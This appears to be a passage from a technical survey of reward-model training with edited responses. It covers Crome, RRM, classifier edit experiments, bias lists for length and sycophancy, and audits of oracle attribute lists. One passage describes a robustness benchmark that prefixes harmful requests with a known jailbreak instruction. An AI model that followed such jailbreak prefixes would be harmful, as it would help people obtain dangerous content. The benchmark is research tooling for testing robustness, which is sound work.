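The simplest way to measure the harm from omitting an attribute is to leave one out on purpose and then test the model on it. Joshi and He did this with text classifiers to see whether the effect in their linear model also occurs with real language. They trained each classifier on one kind of edit and tested it on the others.

### Text classifiers trained on one kind of edit

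Joshi and He took most of their data from SNLI, a natural language inference dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Annotators had already edited some of these pairs to change the correct label, and Joshi and He used grammatical rules to sort the edits into six kinds. A lexical edit replaces a few words with others of the same part of speech, such as "swimming" with "running". A phrase replacement swaps one short phrase for another. Insertions only add words, and deletions only remove them. Of the last two kinds, one changes a negation and the other changes a quantity. An annotator who only inserts words is like an oracle model with only one attribute on its list.

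Each training set held 700 original examples and 700 edited versions, all with the same kind of edit. A baseline set held 1,400 unedited examples. Joshi and He fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, five times on each set. Only three of the six kinds of edit were common enough to train on, but all six were available for testing. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Phrase replacement | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
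|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions by about 4 points and reduced it on negations by 14. The standard deviation across runs was 2 to 4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Across the five kinds of edit it had not seen, the classifier trained on insertions averaged 65.9% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for the baseline. The classifier trained on lexical edits averaged 67.5%, compared with 72.2%.

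Training on phrase replacements did not cause this damage. The classifier roughly matched the baseline on the other five kinds of edit, though it was slightly worse on phrase replacements themselves. Joshi and He suggest that the category is broad enough to include most lexical edits. Training on insertions also helped with deletions, perhaps because a deletion is an insertion in reverse. So the harm from an incomplete list of attributes depends on how much the listed attributes overlap with the missing ones. In the abdominal-pain example, edits to accuracy might teach a reward model something about stated uncertainty, since an unqualified diagnosis that nobody could make from a written description is arguably also inaccurate.

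The linear model predicts that an unedited feature loses all its weight when there are as many edited copies as originals, as there are here. But the RoBERTa classifier still got 55% of the negation examples right, compared with about a third for guessing among three labels. RoBERTa had already been pretrained on a large amount of text, and real edits rarely change exactly one feature, which may explain the difference.

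A second experiment used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Classifiers trained only on edited BoolQ pairs did no better than guessing, so Joshi and He kept most of the original data, and only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edited. Training on negations then lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points on lexical edits and phrase replacements, and raised it by 8 points on insertions. Training on lexical edits beat the baseline on all five kinds of edit tested. The harm may have been milder in this experiment because so few examples were edited, which would also reduce the harm in the linear model, but the task was different too.

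If missing kinds of edit are the problem, adding them should help. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples, started with insertions only, and added one kind of edit at a time. Accuracy on MNLI, a separate inference dataset, rose as they added more kinds. With every kind included, training on the edited data gave higher accuracy than training on the same amount of unedited data.

This advantage disappeared above roughly 2,000 examples, where unedited data gave better accuracy on MNLI. Joshi and He think that new original examples kept bringing in new features, while annotators kept making the same few kinds of edit. The advantage also depended on the language model. BERT, the older model, scored 60.2% on MNLI after training on edited data and 59.7% after training on unedited data, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% and 73.8%. A model that has already learned the relevant features has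 less to gain from edits and can still lose accuracy.

### New spurious cues from the edits

The annotators' edits also strengthened two spurious cues already present in SNLI. One was negation words. When the second sentence contains "no" or "not", the right label is usually contradiction, and this was true even more often in the edited data. A classifier that relies on this cue will mislabel sentences that contain a negation but contradict nothing. Joshi and He tested this on MNLI examples with the meaningless phrase "and false is not true" added to the second sentence. Accuracy was 57.5% after training on unedited data and 49.6% after training on edited data. On natural MNLI examples that contain a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 63.3% and 55.7%, respectively.

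The other cue is word overlap. If nearly all the words of the second sentence also occur in the first, the second usually follows from the first, and the edited data strengthened this pattern too. It is unknown whether this made classifiers worse, because classifiers trained on either the edited or the unedited data had accuracy below 10% on a test designed to make the cue misleading.

Negation and word overlap became spurious cues even though nobody had listed them as attributes to reward. The annotators had to express each change of meaning in words, and they tended to choose the same ones. A language model that writes thousands of edits will also repeat certain patterns. An audit of the attribute list would miss this problem, because the edits can add a spurious cue even when the list is entirely correct.

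These results come from classifiers. As the linear arithmetic showed, causal pairs alone should do less harm to an omitted attribute in a reward model than in a classifier, and the neutral pairs are the greater concern. The damage an omission does to a reward model therefore has to be measured separately, and most of the available evidence comes from Crome.

### Crome's overall results

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with RRM and with a plain reward model trained only on the original comparisons. Their main benchmark, RewardBench, has 2,985 prompts in four groups covering ordinary chat, harder chat ("Chat-Hard"), safety, and reasoning. They trained each method in a pairwise form, which compares two responses directly, and in a Bradley-Terry form. The table shows accuracy in percent for models built on Gemma-2-9B, averaged over three training runs.

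| Form | Method | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Plain | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| Pairwise | RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Pairwise | Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
| Bradley-Terry | Plain | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Bradley-Terry | RRM | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| Bradley-Terry | Crome | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

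Crome has the best average in both the pairwise and Bradley-Terry forms, and the averages vary little between runs. But safety and reasoning account for over 90% of its pairwise lead over RRM, and Crome would trail RRM in the Bradley-Terry form without the safety questions.

The safety gain may come partly from a separate prompt for safety questions. The published prompt for degrading responses has the heading "Non-Safety", which suggests that such a prompt existed. If so, the designers supplied some knowledge about safety that the oracle's attribute list did not have to contain. The gain would still be real, but it would be weaker evidence that automatically generated lists are good enough.

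Neither seeing more data nor copying the oracle's judgments explains Crome's overall gain well. When Srivastava and colleagues gave RRM 50% more examples, its average stayed at 82.6%, while Crome trained on two thirds of its usual data still reached 86.0%. The oracle, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 85.0% when asked directly which response was better, about 3 points below the reward model trained on its edits.

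Crome's lead over RRM shrinks from 5.3 points to 1.8 when the original data comes from Skywork, a stronger preference dataset than UltraFeedback. With 20,000 Skywork queries, the plain model averages 85.4% across the four groups, RRM 88.6% and Crome 90.4%. The smaller lead fits the break-even formula in the linear model, where augmentation helps less when the spurious cues in the original data are weaker. The lead could also have shrunk only because a model at 88.6% has less room to improve.

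reWordBench, the benchmark of reworded items, uses several kinds of change. Some follow a template, such as adding quotation marks, attaching a random Twitter handle, or repeating "and true is true". Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typing errors, paraphrases, or translation into Spanish and back. The rest apply to particular subjects: for example, they shorten the variable names in code or put a known jailbreak instruction in front of a harmful request. The benchmark's creators had not released it, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from its description and report results for 23 changes.

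In the pairwise form on Gemma-2-9B, the plain model averaged 60.0%, RRM 64.7% and Crome 72.7%. The paper's chart for a comparison of this kind shows Crome leading RRM by an average of 9.1 points, with gains on 21 of the 23 changes. A few very large gains raise that average: about 50 points on each of two jailbreak changes, 28 on a third, and 24.5 on a change to the format of arithmetic answers. The median gain is still a substantial 5.6 points.

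Neither reWordBench nor RewardBench tests directly for omitted attributes. reWordBench changes things that should not matter, so it mostly measures whether Crome ignores spurious attributes. RewardBench would reveal an omission only if enough of its pairs depended on the missing attribute. For example, a reward model that no longer rewarded stated uncertainty in medical answers could still do well on both.

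Accuracy on the original kind of data also doesn't show whether the attribute list is correct. On held-out UltraFeedback comparisons, the plain pairwise model scored 74.6%, RRM 75.2% and Crome 74.0%. A list would lower this accuracy slightly whether it corrected biased labels or contradicted good ones.

### Replacing the list with five false attributes

Srivastava and colleagues also tested deliberately bad attributes. They replaced the oracle's five attributes for each query with the same five for every query: emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. They describe these as commonly spurious and report that RewardBench performance degraded significantly.

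How much it degraded is harder to determine. A bar chart shows accuracy relative to the plain model, with the labels +4.6 for the average, −0.7 for chat, +7.1 for Chat-Hard, +7.4 for safety and +4.6 for reasoning. Neither the caption nor the text identifies which two models the labels compare. The labels do not match Crome's lead over the plain model in the main results, which was 6.6 points on average and 8.5 on reasoning.

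Judging by the paper's other charts, each label probably gives Crome's lead over the version with the false list, just as the labels on the reWordBench chart give Crome's lead over RRM. If so, and if the chart uses the Crome models from the main results, the reward model scored 4.6 points lower with the false list than with the oracle's list, but still about 2.0 points higher than the plain model. If the labels instead give the false-list version's lead over the plain model, the false list lowered the score by only about 2.0 points. If the chart uses a different training run of Crome, the labels alone do not show how the false list compares with no augmentation.

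Under either of the first two readings, a list of supposedly worthless attributes was better than no augmentation, but in the theory section's worked example, a list with one false item was worse than none. Several things could explain the difference. If the false-list version kept the neutral pairs, those alone may have helped, since RRM gains 1.3 points over the plain model without any list. Fluency is also a doubtful choice for a false attribute, because a garbled answer is worse than a readable one. And a language model asked to improve a response's formatting may also improve other things.

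RewardBench may also be a poor test for this damage. A reward model could learn to prefer emoji and lose little accuracy there if few pairs differ in their use of emoji. Srivastava and colleagues have a more suitable test for length, which uses only the RewardBench pairs in which the correct response is shorter. Where it is shorter by at least 100 tokens (761 pairs), the plain model scores 63.5%, RRM 67.7% and Crome 83.2%. They report only these three models. Running the same test on the false-list version would show whether putting length on the list taught the reward model to prefer longer answers.

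The experiment also changes several things at once. It adds five false attributes, removes all the attributes that the oracle considered causal, and replaces lists written for each query with one fixed list. Some of the lost accuracy may come from using a fixed list. A control with a fixed list of plausible virtues, such as accuracy and relevance, would have helped test this.

Crome's paper reports no test that removes one true attribute and keeps the rest. Such a test would be fairly cheap, because every causal pair already belongs to a named attribute. A developer could delete the pairs for stated uncertainty, add enough pairs for other attributes to keep the total constant, and retrain. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that a training run takes 10 to 16 hours on eight GPUs and that one RRM run costs about $300. The developer would then test the reward model on edits to stated uncertainty,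 much as Joshi and He tested classifiers on kinds of edits that were absent from training. Repeating this with and without neutral pairs would show whether the ties cause most of the harm, as the arithmetic suggests. Deleting the pairs for 10%, 50% and then all of the queries would show how quickly the harm grows.

The paper comes closest to testing a partly altered attribute list when it changes the oracle. Replacing Gemini with the smaller Gemma-3-27B lowered Crome's RewardBench average from 87.8% to 85.2% and its reWordBench average from 73.1% to 67.9%, though both results still beat RRM. The two oracles' lists only partly overlap, but Gemma also wrote the edits, so either the lists or the edits could have caused the drops. Having one model write edits from the other's lists would separate the two effects.

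### Where Crome lost ground

In the Bradley-Terry form, Crome scored 3.3 points below RRM on Chat-Hard, a gap several times the variation between runs. When Srivastava and colleagues built the reward models on Qwen2.5-7B, Crome also trailed RRM on Chat-Hard in both forms, by 3.1 and 1.0 points. With the small Gemma-2-2B, it led RRM in both forms, by 6.3 and 4.3 points. Crome beat the plain model on Chat-Hard in every case.

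An incomplete list of attributes could cause such losses. As a judge, Gemini scored only 69.1% on these questions, against RRM's 72.0%, and a model that often misjudges a kind of question may also misidentify what matters in it. But the oracle writes its lists without reference to the model that Crome will train, so the list alone can't explain why Crome trails RRM with one base model and leads with another. The neutral pairs also matter, since removing them lowered the pairwise model's Chat-Hard score by several points.

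On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, Crome has the best overall score, 63.6%, compared with 62.0% for RRM and 58.0% for the plain model, but it scores lower than the plain model on two of the six subsets.

| RewardBench 2 subset | Plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 58.7 | 55.8 | 65.3 |
| Precise instruction following | 33.8 | 37.5 | 31.9 |
| Mathematics | 63.9 | 66.1 | 61.8 |
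| Safety | 54.9 | 57.3 | 66.7 |
| Focus | 58.6 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Ties | 77.9 | 79.9 | 81.9 |

Omission is a possible but unproven explanation for Crome's lower score on precise instructions. A requirement such as an exact word count is specific to one query, and an oracle that returns broad qualities like clarity and completeness could easily leave it out. For a training query in the paper that asked for a 100-word article about learning JavaScript, Gemini listed clarity, concepts, resources, examples and relevance, but not length. This single list doesn't show how common such gaps were, or whether they caused the lower score. The differences are also small. The percentages are consistent with subsets of 160 and 183 questions, which would mean Crome got 9 fewer right than RRM on instructions and 8 fewer on mathematics. Crome did better than both RRM and the plain model in one of the paper's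 examples, where the prompt asked for a list of fruit to be sorted. Crome chose the response that kept the duplicates, while the other two chose one that dropped them.

The mathematics result also conflicts with the one on the original RewardBench, where Crome gained 7 points over RRM on reasoning. If the oracle regularly omitted something important about mathematical answers, the effect should appear on both benchmarks, unless the gain on the original RewardBench came mainly from code.

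Crome's largest loss was on a reWordBench change that appends code. Given a correct and an incorrect program, the change appends each to the other, so both responses contain the same code in a different order. Only the first program in each response runs, because it returns before the second one starts. On Gemma-2-9B in the pairwise form, Crome scored 31.1 points below RRM. With Gemma-3-27B as the oracle, it was still 17.7 points below. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 19.8 points above RRM.

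The loss thus persisted with a different oracle but became a gain with a different base model. This suggests that the base model, or its interaction with the training data, explains the loss more than the list does. Some of Crome's largest gains are just as unstable. The two jailbreak changes that gave gains of 50 and 28 points on Gemma-2-9B gave losses of 4.5 and 9.0 points on Qwen. Gains or losses on individual changes are therefore weak evidence about the quality of a list.

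Some apparent losses may also reflect how the benchmark defines a good response. In one RewardBench item, a user writes of "spiraling into a pit of despair" and asks for emotional support. The benchmark marks a response that declines to help and recommends a professional as better. Crome, RRM and the plain model all give a higher score to one that offers sympathy and some ways to cope. Srivastava and colleagues treat this as a failure and describe it as a conflict between helpfulness and safety. A model trained with an attribute list that gave more weight to empathy would do worse on this item, but many people would still prefer it.

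### Listing biases instead of virtues

A designer can also list the attributes that a reward model should stop rewarding. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, chose five: length, structure (such as bullet points), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They add to the training data responses edited to exaggerate one of these attributes, and label the exaggerated version as the loser. This list can be wrong in the opposite way to Crome's, because if it includes a useful attribute, the reward model learns to penalize something good.

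The biases were measured using pairs of responses from GPT-4o. The model wrote a response, rewrote it to exaggerate one feature, and then rewrote the exaggerated version to reverse the change. Rewriting can leave traces of its own, such as a smoother style, so the comparison was between the two rewritten versions, which should share most of those traces. Three people judged each of the 100 pairs for each feature, and the majority decided.

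Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the exaggerated version, and miscalibration is the share in which the model disagrees with the human majority. The ideal skew is the rate at which humans prefer the exaggerated version, which need not be zero or 50%, since people sometimes like more structure or detail.

Before any correction, the preference models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs. For four reward models trained on Skywork data, disagreement exceeded 50% on jargon and vagueness. Three language models used as judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. An oracle that writes attribute lists is also a language model, so its lists may also be too favorable to agreement, though judging responses and naming attributes are different tasks.

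The training data offer a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, annotators chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. Even this slight imbalance can lead to a high skew, because skew does not measure how strong a preference is. If two responses differ only in jargon, a reward model with a tiny positive weight on jargon will prefer the version with more of it every time. The resulting difference in score may be small, and it matters less when the responses also differ in accuracy.

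After fine-tuning on the added pairs, the average gap between model skew and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and overall performance on RewardBench held steady. Average miscalibration, which measures disagreement with people on individual pairs, fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%. The skew gap can shrink while most of this disagreement remains because a model can prefer jargon as often as people do, but in different pairs. Training pairs that always penalize jargon can weaken a reward model's preference for it, but they contain no examples where a technical term is the right choice.

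Treating structure as a bias shows how such a list can go wrong. Models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and reward models disagreed with people on only about 15%. If both figures describe the same models, people preferred the structured version in roughly three quarters of the pairs or more. Always labeling that version the loser would then usually contradict the majority of people. For sycophancy, the same label would contradict the majority about half the time. It would match the majority much more often for vagueness and jargon, where the reward models preferred the exaggerated version and people often did not.

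That comparison assumes that the training pairs resemble the test pairs, and it treats the majority's preference as the standard. A designer may have good reason to reject that standard for sycophancy, since people can enjoy flattery that does them no good. There is less obvious reason to overrule people on bullet points. Bharadwaj and colleagues measure success by agreement with people, so a reward model that learned to dislike all structure would count as worse on their measure.

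A list of biases can also be incomplete, and an average over the five listed biases doesn't measure unlisted ones. If a reward model can no longer use length to predict which response wins, it may rely more on another feature that tends to accompany length, such as a confident tone. Steady performance on RewardBench is some reassurance, but the overall score can stay the same if one bias grows while another shrinks. Researchers can test for such shifts by training against some biases and measuring the others separately.

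## Audits of attribute lists and edited responses

A benchmark reveals little about attributes it does not test, so developers can inspect the training data instead. They can check whether the attribute list is right, then whether each edit changed only what it was supposed to change.

### Agreement between two oracle models

Srivastava and colleagues compared the attribute lists that two oracle models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma-3-27B, wrote for 50 random queries from UltraFeedback. The lists shared an average of 3.72 of their five attributes by GPT-5.1's count and 3.52 by Gemini 3 Pro's.

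The paper counts some overlaps generously. For a query about simulating genetic mutations in C#, it reports an overlap of five out of five, but two of Gemini's attributes, explanation and analysis, match nothing on Gemma's list. It reaches five by matching both "implementation" and "code quality" on Gemma's list to Gemini's "code quality", and both "completeness" and "relevance" to Gemini's "relevance".

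Even if the averages are right, each list has more than one attribute per query that the other lacks. Every such difference is an error by one of the models, which either omitted a causal attribute or included a spurious one.

Agreement between the two models doesn't show that a list is complete, because both can miss the same attribute. For the 100-word JavaScript article mentioned earlier, the two lists shared four attributes and both omitted the word limit, unless "format" in Gemma's list covers it. Shared omissions are especially likely with these two models because Google based Gemma on the research and technology behind Gemini.

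If the models' omissions were independent and everything they listed were causal, the overlap could be used to estimate the total number of causal attributes, just as ecologists estimate animal populations from two separate catches. Two lists of five with 3.72 in common would imply about $5\times5/3.72 \approx 6.7$ causal attributes per query. But if both models omit stated uncertainty in every medical question, their lists could match perfectly, and the estimate would be exactly five.

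Agreement may also be lower for more specific criteria. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites the GER-Eval study, which found that criteria written by one model are consistent with each other but differ considerably between models. Two models can agree on "accuracy" and still disagree about which facts an accurate answer needs.

### Comparison with criteria written by people

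A better test compares a model's list with one written by people who know the task. Most such research uses rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for judging an answer, usually more specific than Crome's attributes. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of responses, each with a recorded human preference. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each query without seeing the responses. A senior reviewer then merged the two versions, keeping only criteria that had consensus. Seven language models judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric of their own, and with the human one. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

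| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Models scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own, although the same model applied both. Writing more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four samples of its own rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two criteria drawn from the human rubric.

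Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria with the human criteria one by one. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. The method that recovered the most started with general criteria that people had chosen.

One of the omissions resembles the abdominal-pain example. A user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to point out that the rate is missing and ask for it. The model's rubric leaves out stated uncertainty and checks the arithmetic instead, so the judge wrongly preferred a response that assumed 3% to one that asked for the rate.

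The gap is probably smaller on ordinary queries. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept difficult pairs, such as those where the worse response was at least 1.5 times as long or sounded more confident. *Rubricon* (2026), which proposes its own rubric generator, attributes every method's fairly poor results on these pairs to this selection. But its generator, which beat all the alternatives, also correlated only modestly with human rubrics, averaging 0.428 across four benchmarks.

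A model-written criterion can be valid without matching a human one, because the human rubrics contain only essential requirements. When Zhang and colleagues rated how necessary each criterion was to the request, 17.9% of the model-written ones got the lowest score, compared with 10.1% of the human ones. False inclusions are therefore probably much rarer than the unmatched rate of 54% to 76%. The evidence of omission is stronger, since the models missed about half or more of the criteria that people considered essential.

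A model may fail to identify a criterion, or leave it out because the list is too short. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) measures these two failures separately in criteria for legal work. Crome's limit of five attributes could cause the second failure, but a longer list would probably fix only part of the problem. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, a method that wrote 4.4 criteria on average recovered 35% of the human criteria, and a method that wrote 15.4 recovered 48%.

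Attribute lists written by people can also be unreliable. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), general rubrics written by people predicted preferences between research reports little better than chance, and rubrics generated for each query did better. This supports writing a new list for every query, as Crome does.

### Testing a list by editing answers to fit it

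Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, compared rubrics using a method much closer to Crome's. GPT-5.6-Terra answered 105 health questions from HealthBench, a benchmark with expert-written rubrics. Three other models, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Opus-5, each wrote a rubric from the question alone. GPT-5.6-Terra then edited its answer, with as few changes as possible, to pass every criterion on a generated rubric or to fail every one. A separate model scored the edited answers on the expert rubric.

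When the edits made an answer fail a generated rubric, the answer lost 55% to 70% of the expert criteria it had previously passed. Edits to pass a generated rubric had a much smaller effect, and only Opus-5's rubrics led to a statistically significant gain, of 11% of the expert criteria that the answers had previously failed. These are net figures, so gains on some criteria could hide losses on others. Edits to pass gained less plausibly because a strong model's answer already meets most of the criteria that both experts and models would list, and the expert criteria it still fails are mostly missing from the generated rubrics.

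Crome both degrades and upgrades answers. If this result carries over to Crome, its labels for degraded answers are mostly right, but many of the upgraded answers it labels as better than the originals are no better by expert standards. The result may carry over only in part, because Crome upgrades responses that have already lost a comparison, which should leave more room for improvement. Skalnes and colleagues also found exceptions to the pattern when Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20 wrote and edited the answers.

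### What else an edit changes

Skalnes and colleagues also edited answers to target one criterion at a time. When they made an answer fail an expert criterion it had passed, at least one other criterion in the same rubric also changed to a fail in 53% of cases. They interpret this as redundancy, meaning the criteria measure similar things, but an edit that changed too much would produce the same result.

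Both problems appear in Crome's global-warming example. The oracle had to name mutually exclusive attributes, but its upgrades for accuracy, completeness and clarity all add nearly the same sentence about greenhouse gases trapping heat in the atmosphere. The reward model is therefore trained on much the same improvement three times under different names.

The edits also change the length of the responses. The table shows how many more words the winning version has than the losing one, counted from the printed texts.

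| Edited attribute | Upgrade of the rejected response | Degradation of the preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +32 | +12 |
| Completeness | +43 | +80 |
| Clarity | +26 | +35 |
| Format | +5 | +3 |
| Conciseness | −9 (failed verification) | −83 |

The accuracy upgrade lengthens the answer from 64 words to 96, because explaining a mechanism takes more words. The conciseness upgrade shortens it to 55. The longer version wins in eight of the nine pairs that passed verification, so a reward model trained only on these pairs could get those eight labels right by preferring the longer version. One example can't show how common this is, but some entanglement between length and quality seems unavoidable, because making an answer more complete requires adding to it.

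### What a checking model can confirm

Crome's verification prompt is supposed to reject off-target changes, but in this example it accepted two edits that contained them. The accuracy upgrade also deleted the sentence "See Table 1 for additional information", which the oracle had listed as a fault of clarity and format. The conciseness degradation introduced a contradiction. In the original answer, cleared land reflects less sunlight, but in the added text, the sunlight is reflected back once the trees are gone.

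Language models can also be too strict. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three of them with expert annotators on 100 samples. When the experts found that a response violated a criterion, the models agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but they were less likely than the experts to accept that a response met one. A strict checker is fairly safe for upgrades because it rejects doubtful improvements, but for degradations it may accept a loss of quality that an expert would not notice.

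Even a perfect checker would not test whether the attribute matters. Emoji are one of the false attributes in Crome's experiment. To find out whether they improve an answer, someone has to compare the two versions without knowing which attribute is supposed to count.

### Rewriting the rewrite

A rewrite also leaves traces of the model that produced it. For example, it may make the text more formal or remove its HTML tags. Srivastava and colleagues cite *RATE* (Reber and colleagues, 2024) for these examples. RATE estimates how strongly an attribute affects a reward model's score when the rewrites are imperfect.

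A single rewrite gives a biased estimate of an attribute's effect if the reward model also responds to the rewriting model's style. Suppose that an accurate answer scores $\Delta = 1$ higher than an otherwise identical inaccurate one, and that the reward model adds $\tau = 0.6$ to any text in the rewriting model's style. The true effect of accuracy is then 1, but the measured gap is $\Delta - \tau = 0.4$ when the rewriting model makes an accurate answer inaccurate, and $\Delta + \tau = 1.6$ when it makes an inaccurate answer accurate.

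*RATE* uses a second rewrite, which here would make the inaccurate version accurate again. Both versions now carry the rewriting model's style. With $r_{\text{acc}}$ and $r_{\text{inacc}}$ for the scores without it,

$$\underbrace{(r_{\text{acc}}+\tau)}_{\text{rewritten twice}}-\underbrace{(r_{\text{inacc}}+\tau)}_{\text{rewritten once}}=\Delta.$$

The bias cancels completely only if the second rewrite restores accuracy to its original level, both rewrites leave the same traces, and those traces add the same amount to the score whether or not the answer is accurate. These are strong assumptions, but comparing the original with the version rewritten twice gives a partial check, since the two would score the same if the edits were perfect.

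Changes that accompany the attribute do not cancel. If the first rewrite removes a 30-word explanation and the second restores it, the estimated effect of accuracy still includes an effect of length. So the method can correct for a rewriting model's general style but not for the kind of entanglement in the global-warming example.

Crome trains on single rewrites, but its design offsets some of this bias in another way. The rewritten version is preferred when the edit is an upgrade and rejected when it is a degradation, so with equal numbers of both, the rewriting model's style doesn't predict the label. If 60% of the pairs left after verification and filtering were upgrades, the Bradley-Terry formula would give that style a bonus of 0.41, as it did for length in the earlier worked example. Counting the upgrade and degradation pairs would be an easy way to check for this imbalance.

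### Checks for length, sycophancy and refusals

Srivastava and colleagues checked their edited responses for three possible problems, starting with length. They plotted the difference in length between winner and loser and found that the causal pairs cluster more tightly around zero than the original comparisons, with no shift towards longer winners. This suggests that large differences are uncommon, but a reward model can also learn from a small difference that is nearly always in the same direction. The plot also combines all attributes, so conciseness edits can offset the others. Reporting the share of pairs with a longer winner for each attribute would be more informative.

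The trained reward model provides better evidence. As reported earlier, Crome was far more accurate than the plain model on pairs in which the correct answer was the shorter one, so any length cue in the edits did not give Crome a stronger length bias on that test.

GPT-4.1 mini rated responses for sycophancy from 1 to 5, and the upgraded responses scored about as low as the rejected ones they came from. The prompt defined sycophancy as flattery, praise or agreement that reinforces a claim the user has made. Many UltraFeedback queries, such as requests for code or a translation, contain no claim to reinforce, so the check was unlikely to find a problem. Queries in which the user states a wrong opinion would be a harder test.

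The third check measured refusals of dangerous requests. On prompts that GPT-4.1 classified as safety-critical, 21.3% of the upgraded responses were refusals, compared with 17.2% of the originally preferred responses. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the edits make correct refusals more likely. But the standard deviations over three runs were 13.3 and 9.5 points, so the 4.1-point difference could easily be chance. The comparison also uses the wrong baseline, because the upgraded responses were made by editing the rejected ones. Measuring the effect of the edits requires the refusal rate of those rejected responses.

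Nearly four in five of the upgraded responses to these prompts did not refuse. Some of the prompts may have had a safe and helpful answer, but when the request was truly harmful, making the answer more complete made it worse, and Crome would label it as better.

All three checks test for things Srivastava and colleagues had already thought of, so they could not have found an unsuspected cue like the negation words that annotators' edits strengthened in Joshi and He's data. A more open-ended audit would train a simple classifier to pick the winner of each edited pair without seeing the query, then examine which features it uses. This could reveal cues that nobody had named, although a person would still have to decide whether they were spurious.

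### Does beating the oracle show that its lists are good?

In response to doubts about the oracle, Srivastava and colleagues point out that Crome beat its oracle on RewardBench, whether the oracle was Gemini (87.9% to 85.0%) or Gemma (85.2% to 83.0%). They conclude that Crome does more than copy its oracle's preferences. The table breaks the Gemini comparison down by category.

| | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
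|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward model | 98.2 | 63.4 | 76.1 | 84.8 | 80.6 |
| RRM | 96.9 | 72.0 | 73.8 | 87.4 | 82.5 |
| Gemini as judge | 93.6 | 69.1 | 86.3 | 90.9 | 85.0 |
| Crome with Gemini's edits | 97.5 | 72.7 | 87.0 | 94.6 | 87.9 |

RRM, which uses no attribute list, also beats Gemini in both chat categories, so Crome's lead over Gemini there may come from the original comparisons and the ties. On safety, Crome is within a point of Gemini, and the version trained on Gemma's edits scores 2.6 points below Gemma, as expected if the reward model had mostly learned its oracle's standards. The reasoning category is the best evidence for the reply, because Crome beats both RRM and the oracle there by several points.

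The comparison also puts the oracles at a disadvantage, because Srivastava and colleagues had them judge without rubrics, whereas Crome's training data came from the oracle's lists. Zhang and colleagues' seven judges gained 1.6 to 19 points from rubrics they had written themselves, so giving Gemini its own five attributes might close a 3-point gap. If it did, the lists would contain useful information, but Crome would not have surpassed its oracle.

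A reward model could clearly outperform the oracle and still share one of its omissions. For example, if Gemini ignores stated uncertainty both when it lists attributes and when it judges responses, a reward model trained on its edits could ignore stated uncertainty too and still beat Gemini on RewardBench.

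## Human judgments: when people disagree about what counts

The human rubrics in RubricBench kept only criteria the annotators agreed on. This makes them a clean standard for checking an oracle's list, but it leaves out the criteria they disagreed about. On some attributes, most familiarly length, people differ so much that no single list can be right for everyone.

### Length as bias and as information

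Many evaluations treat length as a bias to correct. AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares a system's answers with a reference system's, reports two win rates. The raw rate counts the judge's choices unadjusted. The length-controlled rate uses a regression to estimate how often the system would have won if both sets of answers had been equally long. Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes, offers a similar correction called style control, which adds terms for length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model.

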